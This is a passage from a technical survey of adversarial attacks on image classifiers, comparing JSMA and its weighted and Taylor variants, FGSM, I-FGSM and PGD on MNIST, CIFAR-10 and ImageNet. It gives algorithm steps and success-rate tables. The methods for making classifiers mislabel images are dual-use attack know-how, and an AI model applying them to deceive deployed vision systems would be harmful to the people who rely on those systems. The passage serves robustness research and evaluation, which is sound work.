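This situation can only arise with logits, since the two effects would cancel exactly in every row if the outputs were probabilities. With softmax outputs, the best pair is always the two pixels with the highest individual derivatives, so there is no need to search through pairs.

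Larger groups would let more pixels compensate for one another, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A digit image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 80 million groups of three.

### The algorithm

The version that Papernot and colleagues ran on MNIST brightens pixels and works as follows:

1. Start with the original image, and list every pixel as a candidate.
2. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
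3. For each pair of candidates, add up the two effects on the target (α) and the two effects on the other classes (β). Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the largest α · |β|.
4. Raise both pixels by θ, which is normally 1.
5. Remove a chosen pixel from the candidates if it is now at 0 or 1.
6. Stop if the network outputs the target class, if the attack has reached its limit, or if no candidates remain. Otherwise, return to line 2.

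Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, setting θ to 1 turns every chosen pixel fully white. Papernot and colleagues chose this value because they found that smaller changes needed more pixels. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) tested smaller changes on MNIST with their own variant of JSMA, using steps of 0.1 and letting no pixel move by more than 0.5. The average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, but the average L2 size of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71. The success rate dropped from 100% to 98.2%.

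The limit Υ is the maximum percentage of pixels the attack can change. Each round changes two pixels, so a 784-pixel image allows 784Υ/200 rounds, rounded down. The main experiment used Υ = 14.5%, which allows up to 56 rounds and 112 changed pixels.

### Every choice is final

Papernot and colleagues call their procedure a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". In each round, it greedily picks the pair of pixels with the best score, without considering what will be possible later. A pixel that has been turned white stays white, even if a later change makes it unnecessary. The number of pixels that JSMA changes is therefore an upper limit on the number needed. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts by allowing every pixel to change, then rules out changes to those that matter least.

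The scores are another source of error because they rely on a linear approximation, even though JSMA moves a blank pixel across the entire scale. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it can be about 65,000 times larger for a change of 1 than for the change of 1/255 that I-FGSM makes at each step. JSMA computes new derivatives only after it has changed each pair of pixels.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) puts a bound on this error for attacks that change a few pixels. Let m be the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If an attack changes one pixel by v and the margin's gradient at that pixel is g, then

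|actual change in m − g · v| ≤ λC/2

where C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel does. The prediction is only sure to have the right sign if it is larger than λC/2.

The paper also measures how accurate such predictions are partway through a search for adversarial pixels. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. It was −0.09 on a standard CIFAR-10 model and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. Because these predictions are unreliable, the attack proposed in the paper keeps a change only if it improves the true loss. When it kept every change instead, it failed on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images.

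JSMA also keeps every change without checking whether the pair of pixels had the predicted effect. The measurements come from a different, untargeted search, mostly on models trained to resist attacks, so they may overstate the problem for an ordinary digit classifier. They still suggest that JSMA wastes many of its changes on models that are harder to attack.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their version had 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network misread each image as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts.

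The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of these attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. Success rates for the three sets of images differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so whether the network had seen an image in training made almost no difference. Raising the limit above 14.5% did not increase the success rate much. People could usually still read the digits up to about that level.

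The 97.10% figure depends a good deal on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA with the same limit on another LeNet, with 99.49% test accuracy, and it succeeded in only 87.34% of attempts. The successful attempts changed 44.6 pixels on average. They attributed the lower success rate to their network being better trained, and checked this with a second, less accurate network. JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on that network, more than nine points higher, although its test accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower.

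Darkening pixels worked less well. In 9,000 attempts, Papernot and colleagues reached the target 64.7% of the time, changing 3.62% of the pixels on average when they succeeded. They suggest that removing ink takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler explanation is that most of a digit image is already blank, which leaves few pixels to darken. Wiyatno and Xu found that darkening could work as well as brightening on MNIST when they set no limit on the number of pixels and counted only the easiest target for each image. Both methods then always succeeded, changing an average of 16.9 pixels when darkening and 17.9 when brightening. It seems hard to reach a particular digit by removing ink, but almost any image can lose enough ink to be classified as some other digit.

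Papernot and colleagues also started the attack from a blank image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, it produced shapes that a person can recognise as the digit, which they took as a sign that the saliency maps pick out features relevant to each class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attacks and could not recognise any of the resulting digits. The network evidently classifies some patterns as digits even when they look nothing like one, so the recognisable shapes depend on how JSMA searches as well as on the network.

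### Which digits are hard to change

The attack changed 32 pixels on average, but the number varied widely between digits. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach and 1 and 7 were very hard. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that most of the difference came from how many pixels it took to leave the original class. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of pixels for every pair of digits.

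They summarise this in a measure called hardness. For each pair of original class s and target class t, they ran the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and recorded the success rate τ and the average percentage of changed pixels ε. The hardness is the area under the curve of ε against τ:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

This takes more into account than the average number of pixels changed at a single limit. That average can make a class pair look easy because it leaves out the difficult images on which the attack failed.

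Measuring hardness requires thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues also proposed adversarial distance, which a defender can compute beforehand. It is the share of pixels whose saliency score is zero in the first round. If 196 of the 784 pixels have a positive score for a given target, the distance to that target is 0.75. In practice, they counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances showed a similar pattern to the hardness values. They suggested using the smallest distance over all images and targets as a measure of a network's robustness.

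This measure is weak because it uses only the signs of the derivatives. Dividing every derivative by 100 would make the outputs much less sensitive to each pixel but would leave the distance unchanged. The measure estimates how many options JSMA has at the start, which is only loosely related to how small an adversarial change could be.

### Logits or probabilities

Although Papernot and colleagues preferred logits, later comparisons often favour the softmax version. The table shows the average number of changes needed to reach each image's easiest target. All four attacks always succeeded in this setting.

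| Experiment | JSMA-Z (logits) | JSMA-F (softmax) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 25 |
| MNIST, Wiyatno and Xu | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wiyatno and Xu | 42.2 | 15.5 |

Wiyatno and Xu's figures come from networks they had retrained on the output probabilities of earlier ones, and they found that this retraining made little difference to the attacks. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network is the exception in the table, and the gap there widened with random targets, to 58 changes for JSMA-Z and 110 for JSMA-F. Which variant is better seems to depend on the network. JSMA-F fails almost completely on networks trained by defensive distillation, because their softmax derivatives are nearly zero.

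Carlini and Wagner criticize the logit version, JSMA-Z, for treating every change in a logit as equally important, even if the class has no chance of being predicted. If brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA-Z will not select that pixel. Yet the change would bring the image much closer to the target class, as long as the least likely class stays far behind. They find it perhaps surprising that JSMA-Z works as well as it does on ordinary networks.

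### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

Combey and colleagues correct this flaw by weighting the derivative of each non-target logit by that class's current probability. They justify the change by noting that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss already contains these weights. Suppose the original class has a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01, and the rest 0. Suppose also that a pixel has a derivative of 2 for the target's logit, −1 for the original class's, 3 for that of one of the zero-probability classes, and 0 for the others. The plain sum over the non-target classes is −1 + 3 = 2, so JSMA-Z rejects the pixel. The weighted sum is 0.5 × (−1) + 0 × 3 = −0.5, so Weighted JSMA accepts it with a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

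Taylor JSMA also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by how far the pixel can still move, which is 1 − xᵢ when brightening. The plain JSMA score is the same for a nearly white pixel and a black one with equal derivatives, even though brightening the nearly white pixel has hardly any effect.

Combey and colleagues compared the three attacks on all the test images that their networks classified correctly, 9,949 from MNIST and 8,381 from CIFAR-10. They targeted every wrong class for each image and allowed up to 56 rounds per attempt. For colour images, they counted each of a pixel's three values separately.

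| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

The averages include only successful attempts. The newer attacks succeed on many difficult images where JSMA fails, which probably raises their averages, so the table may understate the improvement. The weighted and Taylor versions were also 1.28 and 1.41 times faster on 1,000 MNIST images because they need fewer rounds.

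### Attacks without a fixed target

JSMA as published requires a target class and a direction, either brightening or darkening. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted version changes the pixel pair that most reduces the output for the true class, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. In every round, their Maximal JSMA scores each pair in both directions, for moving toward each possible target and for moving away from the true class, then makes the change with the highest score. It keeps a record of earlier changes so that it doesn't alternately raise and lower the same pixel.

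Maximal JSMA had more options than JSMA-F with brightening but did not always change fewer pixels. On MNIST, it changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for JSMA-F. But it changed 18.8 rather than 17.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 19.1 rather than 15.5 on CIFAR-10. The comparison favors JSMA-F because its figures count only the easiest target for each image, which an attacker can find only by trying all of them. Even so, Maximal JSMA could have made every choice that led to JSMA-F's smaller totals. It didn't because it takes the highest-scoring change in each round, which can lead to more changes overall.

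The probability weights help here too. Combey and colleagues attacked 1,000 images of traffic signs from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 classes. Weighting raised the non-targeted attack's success rate from 91.35% to 95.31% and cut its running time from about an hour to 13 minutes. Maximal JSMA succeeded on 98.44% of the images but took more than two hours. Weighting raised its success rate to 99.37% and reduced the number of changed values from 19.0 to 15.5.

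### The cost of searching pairs

JSMA's main practical problem is that the work grows too quickly with the size of the image, and Combey and colleagues acknowledge that none of these versions solves it. The 307,000 pairs in a digit image are manageable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and 4.7 million pairs. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, and estimated that a single round would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations. Storing a four-byte score for each entry in a full table of pairs would take almost 290 gigabytes.

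Carlini and Wagner report that the success rate falls sharply without the pair search, so they list both JSMA-Z and JSMA-F as always failing on ImageNet. For JSMA-F, the failure comes more from how people implement the attack than from a real obstacle, since picking the two highest derivatives gives the same pair as the full search.

*Adversarial-Playground* (Norton and Qi, 2017) describes a website that lets visitors generate adversarial digits using a shorter version of JSMA's search. The search considers only pairs in which at least one pixel is among the top k for its effect on the target class. With k set to 15% of the pixels and a limit of 20% on changed pixels, it succeeded as often as JSMA (86.7%) and took 0.48 seconds per image instead of 0.81. With k at 30%, the success rate rose to 89.6%. The shorter search examines a subset of the same pairs, so it can never find one with a higher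 score. Its higher success rate is therefore further evidence that the pair with the highest score is often not the best one to change.

The time barely changed as k rose from 10% to 30%, which suggests that most of the time in that range was spent on steps that don't depend on k, such as computing the forward derivative. That computation takes longer with more classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, address both problems. They argue that researchers have largely abandoned JSMA because it needs so much computation, not because the method is flawed. Their attack is untargeted and replaces the forward derivative with two gradients. One mainly represents lowering the current class's score, and the other represents raising the scores of all the other classes. The attack rescales the two gradients, adds them, and changes the pixels with the largest totals,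 without searching through pairs. It also tries steering the image towards about √N likely classes, out of N in total, and keeps the first attempt that works.

Gao and colleagues report that FastJSMA achieves success rates comparable to JSMA's in 2.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. FastJSMA also runs on ImageNet, where their implementation of JSMA runs out of memory. The new score is not strictly equivalent to the old one, although they describe it as mathematically equivalent. JSMA multiplies the two effects and requires each to have the right sign, whereas the new score is a sum, which can be large because of one effect alone. FastJSMA still ranks pixels by their influence but cannot target a chosen class. The improvements from weighting came from changing the score, which suggests that the amount of computation was not JSMA's only problem.

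## Strength: what it means for one attack to beat another

Researchers call one attack stronger than another if it causes more errors within the same perturbation budget, succeeds with a smaller change, or makes the classifier output a class chosen beforehand when the other attack fails to. With sensible settings, I-FGSM usually does at least as well as FGSM by all three measures, but its advantage ranges from nothing to the difference between a 2% and a 99% success rate.

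### More errors within the same budget

In the paper that introduced I-FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues compared it with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They attacked an Inception v3 classifier with ordinary training, using budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32/255 and fell to almost zero at 128/255. I-FGSM caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48/255, but larger budgets did not make it stronger. The iterative least-likely-class method made the classifier mislabel most images even at small budgets.

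FGSM's advantage at the largest budgets comes from wrecking the picture. At those sizes, people cannot recognise the images either.

The same large budgets also expose a weakness in I-FGSM. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which would fool any classifier. A budget of 128/255 allows that grey image, and I-FGSM's 132 steps of one level each are enough to reach it. Yet the attack did no better than at much smaller budgets, so its search missed far more harmful changes that were within the budget.

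In a follow-up paper, Kurakin and colleagues give exact top-1 accuracies for an Inception v3 with ordinary training:

| Attack | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| I-FGSM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, 20 steps of I-FGSM left only 3.6 percentage points fewer images correctly classified than a single step towards the least likely class. At 2/255 and 4/255, I-FGSM was slightly weaker than the single-step attack. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 made the single-step attack less effective.

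FGSM's error rate on these networks was between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In a smaller test on 1,000 images at 16/255 it was 65%, which leaves 35% correct. Putting that figure beside the others separates the effect of repeating the step from the effect of changing its aim:

| Aim of each step | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class | 35% (FGSM) | 25.9% (I-FGSM) |
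| Towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 0.7% |

Taking more steps alone lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and changing the objective alone lowered it by about 5. Doing both lowered it by 34. Most of the drop therefore came from combining the two changes, and the choice of objective mattered about as much as the number of steps. In these figures, any wrong label counts as a success, even for methods that target a particular class.

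I-FGSM beats FGSM by a wider margin when attacks are judged by top-5 accuracy. In the 1,000-image test, I-FGSM produced a top-1 error rate of 78%, compared with 65% for FGSM, and a top-5 error rate of 76%, compared with 46%. FGSM often pushed the true class just out of first place, while I-FGSM usually pushed it out of the top five. In the 50,000-image results at 16/255, I-FGSM left 25.9% of images correct by top-1 and 28.8% by top-5, so it seems to have either pushed the true class out of the top five or barely affected the image.

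### Why I-FGSM stalled on Inception v3

The plateau is not a general property of I-FGSM or of this kind of network. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, also attacked a normally trained Inception v3. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and I-FGSM on 100%. On three other ImageNet networks, FGSM succeeded on 55% to 73% of images and I-FGSM on at least 98.6%. FGSM did about as well here as in the earlier experiments, which suggests something went wrong in the later steps of the earlier I-FGSM runs.

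The cross-entropy loss may explain why a multi-step attack fails. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) names it as one of two causes of such failures, along with a fixed step size. The gradient of this loss weights each rival class by its probability, so every term is tiny if the network is almost certain of the true class. FGSM and I-FGSM use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless it is rounded to zero. If the true class's logit is 110 above all the others, each rival has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which the usual 32-bit format rounds to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

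Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 model built to resist attacks. They ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of about 8/255, after dividing all the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing by a constant never changes which class has the highest score, so all four versions give the same labels. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD mostly failed. The same attack found many more adversarial examples when the logits were smaller.

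Yu (2025) supports this account in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifying rounding and underflow (numbers too small to store) as the main sources of error in such gradients. Yu proposes a loss that rescales the logits to keep the error small, and reports stronger attacks with it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Vanishing gradients would explain both halves of the Inception v3 results. An attack that aims at the least likely class does not have this problem on a confident network. Its gradient is roughly the gradient of the true class's logit minus the gradient of the target's logit, and it does not shrink toward zero because the true class, not the target, has nearly all the probability. The iterative least-likely-class method could therefore make progress on images where I-FGSM could not start.

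For Inception v3 this is only a hypothesis, since the rescaling test used a different model. Label smoothing, which is part of the standard training recipe for Inception v3, is some evidence against it. It trains the network to give the true class a probability slightly below 1, which should make gradients of exactly zero rare. The other possible explanation, the fixed step size, is also untested on this network.

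### Smaller changes and chosen classes

Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks by how much each had to change an image. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM or I-FGSM produced the target label, with I-FGSM's step size fixed at 1/256. They counted an attack as successful however large the change was. They tested on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly.

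The table gives the average L∞ size of the successful changes on a 0 to 1 scale, where 0.004 is about 1/255. Success rates below 100% are in brackets.

| Dataset and target | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest class | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, random class | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, hardest class | never succeeded | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest class | 0.015 (99%) | 0.008 | 0.009 |
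| CIFAR-10, random class | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest class | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random class | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 |
| ImageNet, least likely class | never succeeded | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 |

When any wrong class counts as success, I-FGSM has a modest advantage. Its changes were about a third smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and about half the size on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, both attacks needed changes of 0.004, which is about the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold. At that budget, I-FGSM's first step is the same as FGSM, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

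The untargeted ImageNet result for FGSM is also hard to reconcile with other work. FGSM needed only about 1/255 to fool Inception v3 on every image here, but Kurakin and colleagues found that more than 30% of images were still classified correctly at 2/255, and FGSM failed on over a quarter of the images in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The tie in the table may be partly due to details of the experiment, and it is weak evidence that the two attacks are equally strong.

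The differences are much larger when the attacker needs a particular class. FGSM reached a random class in about half the attempts on the two ten-class datasets and in 2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It almost never reached the hardest class. I-FGSM succeeded in at least 98% of attempts in every row. The perturbation sizes in the random-class rows understate I-FGSM's advantage, because FGSM's averages cover only its successful attempts, presumably the easier ones.

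FGSM does so badly because a larger ε only moves the image further along the same path. The search succeeds only if this path happens to cross the region the network assigns to the target class. There may be many other classes on the way to a distant one, and the image eventually turns into noise. I-FGSM can change direction towards the target at each step.

In the table, Carlini and Wagner's own attack is stronger than I-FGSM on ImageNet, where it reached the least likely class with changes a third of the size. It took about ten times as long as I-FGSM, and its changes were only slightly smaller on MNIST. For the easiest class on CIFAR-10, I-FGSM's changes were smaller.

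### Networks trained to resist attacks

FGSM can lower the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network so far that a multi-step attack can't lower it much more. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way, FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so even a perfect attack could have lowered it by only another 6.4 points. Adversarial training leaves more room to measure the difference between FGSM and a stronger attack. The next table covers networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples and then attacked with full access to their weights.

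| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, ε = 0.3** | | |
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | |
| None | 0 | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

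On CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD fooled the network on about a third more images than FGSM did. Accuracy fell by about one point for each extra gradient computation from 1 to 7, and by about a third of a point for each one from 7 to 20. On MNIST, the last 1,200 computations lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

Durgule recorded the first step of a PGD attack at which a network mislabeled each image. The experiment used 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images for each of three small networks. It ran PGD once per image from a random start, with a budget of 0.1 and 20 steps of 0.025.

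The network with ordinary training failed mostly at the first step, although that step used only a quarter of the budget. In a separate evaluation with three restarts, it misclassified all 10,000 test images. The network trained on examples with ε = 0.1 had failures spread widely across the steps. The network trained with ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps.

Durgule concludes that the step at which images fail separates robust networks from weaker ones better than the loss does, but the conclusion about the loss does not follow from the numbers compared, because they come from attacks with different budgets. With a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the end of the attack (0.388 and 0.440). Their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% were measured with a budget of 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, their robust accuracies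 were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. The record of when images fail is still useful.

### Recent classifiers

FGSM is still much weaker than multi-step attacks on newer networks. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) includes tests of DeiT, a family of vision transformers (networks that process a picture as a set of small patches). The DeiT models had no adversarial training. The images came from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and every attack in the table had a budget of 8/255.

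| Attack | Steps | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.4% | 80.9% | 81.5% |
| FGSM | 1 | 18.8% | 40.7% | 45.4% |
| One step from a random start | 1 | 6.6% | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 1.1% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

I-FGSM fooled DeiT-Small on most of the images where FGSM had failed, and adding momentum fooled it on nearly all the rest. Momentum made little difference in Dong and colleagues' white-box results, where plain I-FGSM already succeeded on almost every image.

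The random start had a surprisingly large effect. The random-start attack computes one gradient, as FGSM does, but at a random point in the box, then takes a step of 10/255 and clips the result to the budget. On DeiT-Small, it left about half as many images correctly classified as FGSM did. Its average change is smaller than FGSM's, roughly 6.9/255 instead of 8/255, because many pixel values end up short of the edge of their range. Part of FGSM's weakness on these networks must therefore come from where it computes its gradient or how far it moves, not only from taking a single step.

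The gap is even wider for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) tested it on images it had classified perfectly, with an L∞ limit of 0.1. Accuracy fell to 91.16% under FGSM and to 8.4% under PGD.

Single-step and iterative attacks are much closer in strength at small budgets. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM with 7-step PGD during adversarial fine-tuning of ViT and Swin transformers. With a small ε, the two attacks produced similar perturbations and losses. As ε grew, the perturbations became less alike and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD. This fits with the linear approximation becoming less accurate over longer distances.

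### What the extra steps cost

Gradient computations take up most of an attack's running time, and FGSM needs only one per image. The gradient at the original image does not depend on ε, so FGSM can reuse it for every budget, with one more pass through the network each time to get the predicted label. I-FGSM has to start again for each budget, because clipping at a different distance changes its path.

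Common advice is to run PGD for at least 1,000 steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, show that most of those steps are wasted. They attacked a normally trained ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. The median number of steps needed to fool it was three. Three steps can change a pixel by at most 3/255, so the network misclassified at least half of the images before the attack could use its full budget.

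Successful PGD attacks were almost as quick on 12 models from RobustBench, taking a median of 2 or 3 steps and an average of between 3 and 8, depending on the model. Nearly all of the computation went to images on which PGD failed, each of which normally takes the full 1,000 steps.

Doldo and colleagues noticed that PGD often enters a loop on these images. With a fixed step size, the next point depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever, as large steps did in the earlier two-variable example. Stopping at the first repeat therefore gives exactly the same robust accuracy as continuing. For a large ConvNeXt model on ImageNet, this cut gradient computations from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. On two of the four CIFAR-100 models, however, PGD repeated itself so rarely within 1,000 steps that the reduction was below 2%.

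Their tables also show that later steps achieve little. On seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, raising the limit from 500 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points. Restarting from a new random point after each loop, within a total of 500 steps, lowered it by at most 0.34 points. However, a few images resist the attack for thousands of steps, and some networks, such as the one with a logit penalty that Mosbach and colleagues attacked, need far more restarts.

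Another reason the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength is that steps of the wrong size achieve little. Rajhans and Khawarey saw this with steps too short to use the whole budget, and Croce and Hein found that the loss soon stops rising with most fixed step sizes. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget. Whenever progress slows, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

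Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss, and Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Doldo and colleagues found plain PGD stronger on five of their seven CIFAR models, by 7 to 11 points on four of them. Croce and Hein's average difference was under one point, so these larger gaps may be due more to how each group set up the attacks than to the attacks themselves.

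In Croce and Hein's experiments, changing the loss made a larger difference than changing the step size. The most consistent version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss, and Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size, lowered this to 54.00%. Keeping plain PGD but replacing the loss with the highest rival logit minus the true class's logit lowered accuracy to 50.42% with the same number of gradient computations.

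## Sparsity: how many pixels must change

An attack is sparse if it changes few pixels, regardless of how much it changes each one. L0 measures sparsity by counting the changed pixels. A sparse change can still be large in L2 and L∞, as when JSMA turns pixels white.

A sparse change can be easy to see. Carlini and Wagner found that nearly all the digits altered by their L2 attack looked the same as the originals, while the changes made by their L0 attack were noticeable. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats sparsity and visibility as separate goals, and its attack minimises a sum with a weight for each.

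### Counting pixels or colour values

L0 can count either changed pixels or changed colour values, and each pixel has three values. With a limit of 24 values, an attack can change all three values in 8 pixels or one value in each of 24 pixels.

Researchers count either changed pixels or changed color values. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) counts pixels, as do Zhong and Liu (2024) in *Sparse-PGD*, because they consider it more meaningful. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) count values in *σ-zero*, which gives a CIFAR-10 image 3,072 places to change instead of 1,024. JSMA also counts values, but Carlini and Wagner doubt that this makes sense as a limit on a real attacker, who would have little reason to change a pixel's red value but not its blue one.

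Whether the limit applies to pixels or to individual colour values can matter more than which attack is used. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran the same attack under both limits. On an ImageNet network, the error rate was 98.2% with a limit of 50 pixels and 92.8% with a limit of 50 values. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks with an L1 limit, it was 81.0% with 24 pixels and 38.3% with 24 values.

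### Why repeated sign steps stay dense

FGSM moves every pixel value that has a nonzero gradient, because an L∞ limit does not restrict how many values change. I-FGSM repeats the same kind of step under the same limit, so its changes are not sparse either.

I-FGSM leaves a value unchanged only if its upward and downward steps cancel exactly. If the signs were completely random over 20 steps, about 18% of values would return to where they started, but only about 0.5% of colour pixels would stay the same, because all three of a pixel's values must be unchanged. Real gradients keep their signs more consistently, so exact cancellation is even rarer. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) likewise observe in *SparseFool* that L2 and L∞ attacks distort almost every pixel.

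FGSM can leave some pixels of a handwritten digit unchanged, because blank pixels are already at 0 and cannot be made darker. If 600 of a digit's 784 pixels are blank and the gradient points towards black for half of those, FGSM leaves 300 pixels unchanged. It still changes 484, compared with JSMA's average of 32.

### Separating sparsity from repetition

The number of steps and the number of changed pixels are separate choices, which gives four combinations:

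| | Changes nearly every pixel | Changes a few pixels |
|---|---|---|
| **One gradient** | FGSM | Top k pixels from one gradient |
| **Gradient recomputed many times** | I-FGSM | JSMA |

FGSM and JSMA differ both in how many times they compute the gradient and in how many pixels they change. If JSMA reaches a target class that FGSM misses, it could be because JSMA recomputes the gradient or because it makes large changes to a few pixels. Comparing FGSM with I-FGSM isolates the effect of repetition much better. Isolating the effect of sparsity would require comparing FGSM with an attack that computes one gradient and changes only a few pixels.

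Such an attack computes the gradient at the original image and uses it to estimate, for each pixel, how much the loss would rise if that pixel moved to the more harmful end of its range. It then moves the k pixels with the highest estimates to those ends.

For a linear model, choosing the k pixels with the largest effect gives the best possible k-pixel change, just as FGSM gives the best change within an L∞ limit. Croce and colleagues show this for binary inputs. Each input can only flip, and each flip changes the output by a fixed amount, so the attacker flips the k inputs that most reduce the correct class's score.

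In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. Take three blank pixels, a, b and c, and the loss

L(a, b, c) = 3a + 2.8b + 2c − 2.5ab + 3bc

where the model misclassifies the image if the loss exceeds 4. Pixels a and b might both blur the same edge of a digit, so changing the second adds little. Pixels b and c might form a new stroke, which has more effect when it is complete.

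At the start, the gradient is (3, 2.8, 2). With k = 2, the one-gradient attack picks a and b. A search that recomputes the gradient also picks a first, but b would then add only 0.3 and c would add 2, so the search picks c next.

| Method | Pixels changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top two from one gradient | a and b | 3.3 |
| Recompute after each pixel | a and c | 5.0 |
| Try every pair | b and c | 7.8 |

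Recomputing turns a failure into a success here but does not find the best pair. If the threshold were 6, the recomputing search would have to change all three pixels, although changing b and c would be enough. JSMA would do worse than this search in its first round because it scores a pair by adding the pixels' separate effects. It would choose a and b, and recompute only afterwards.

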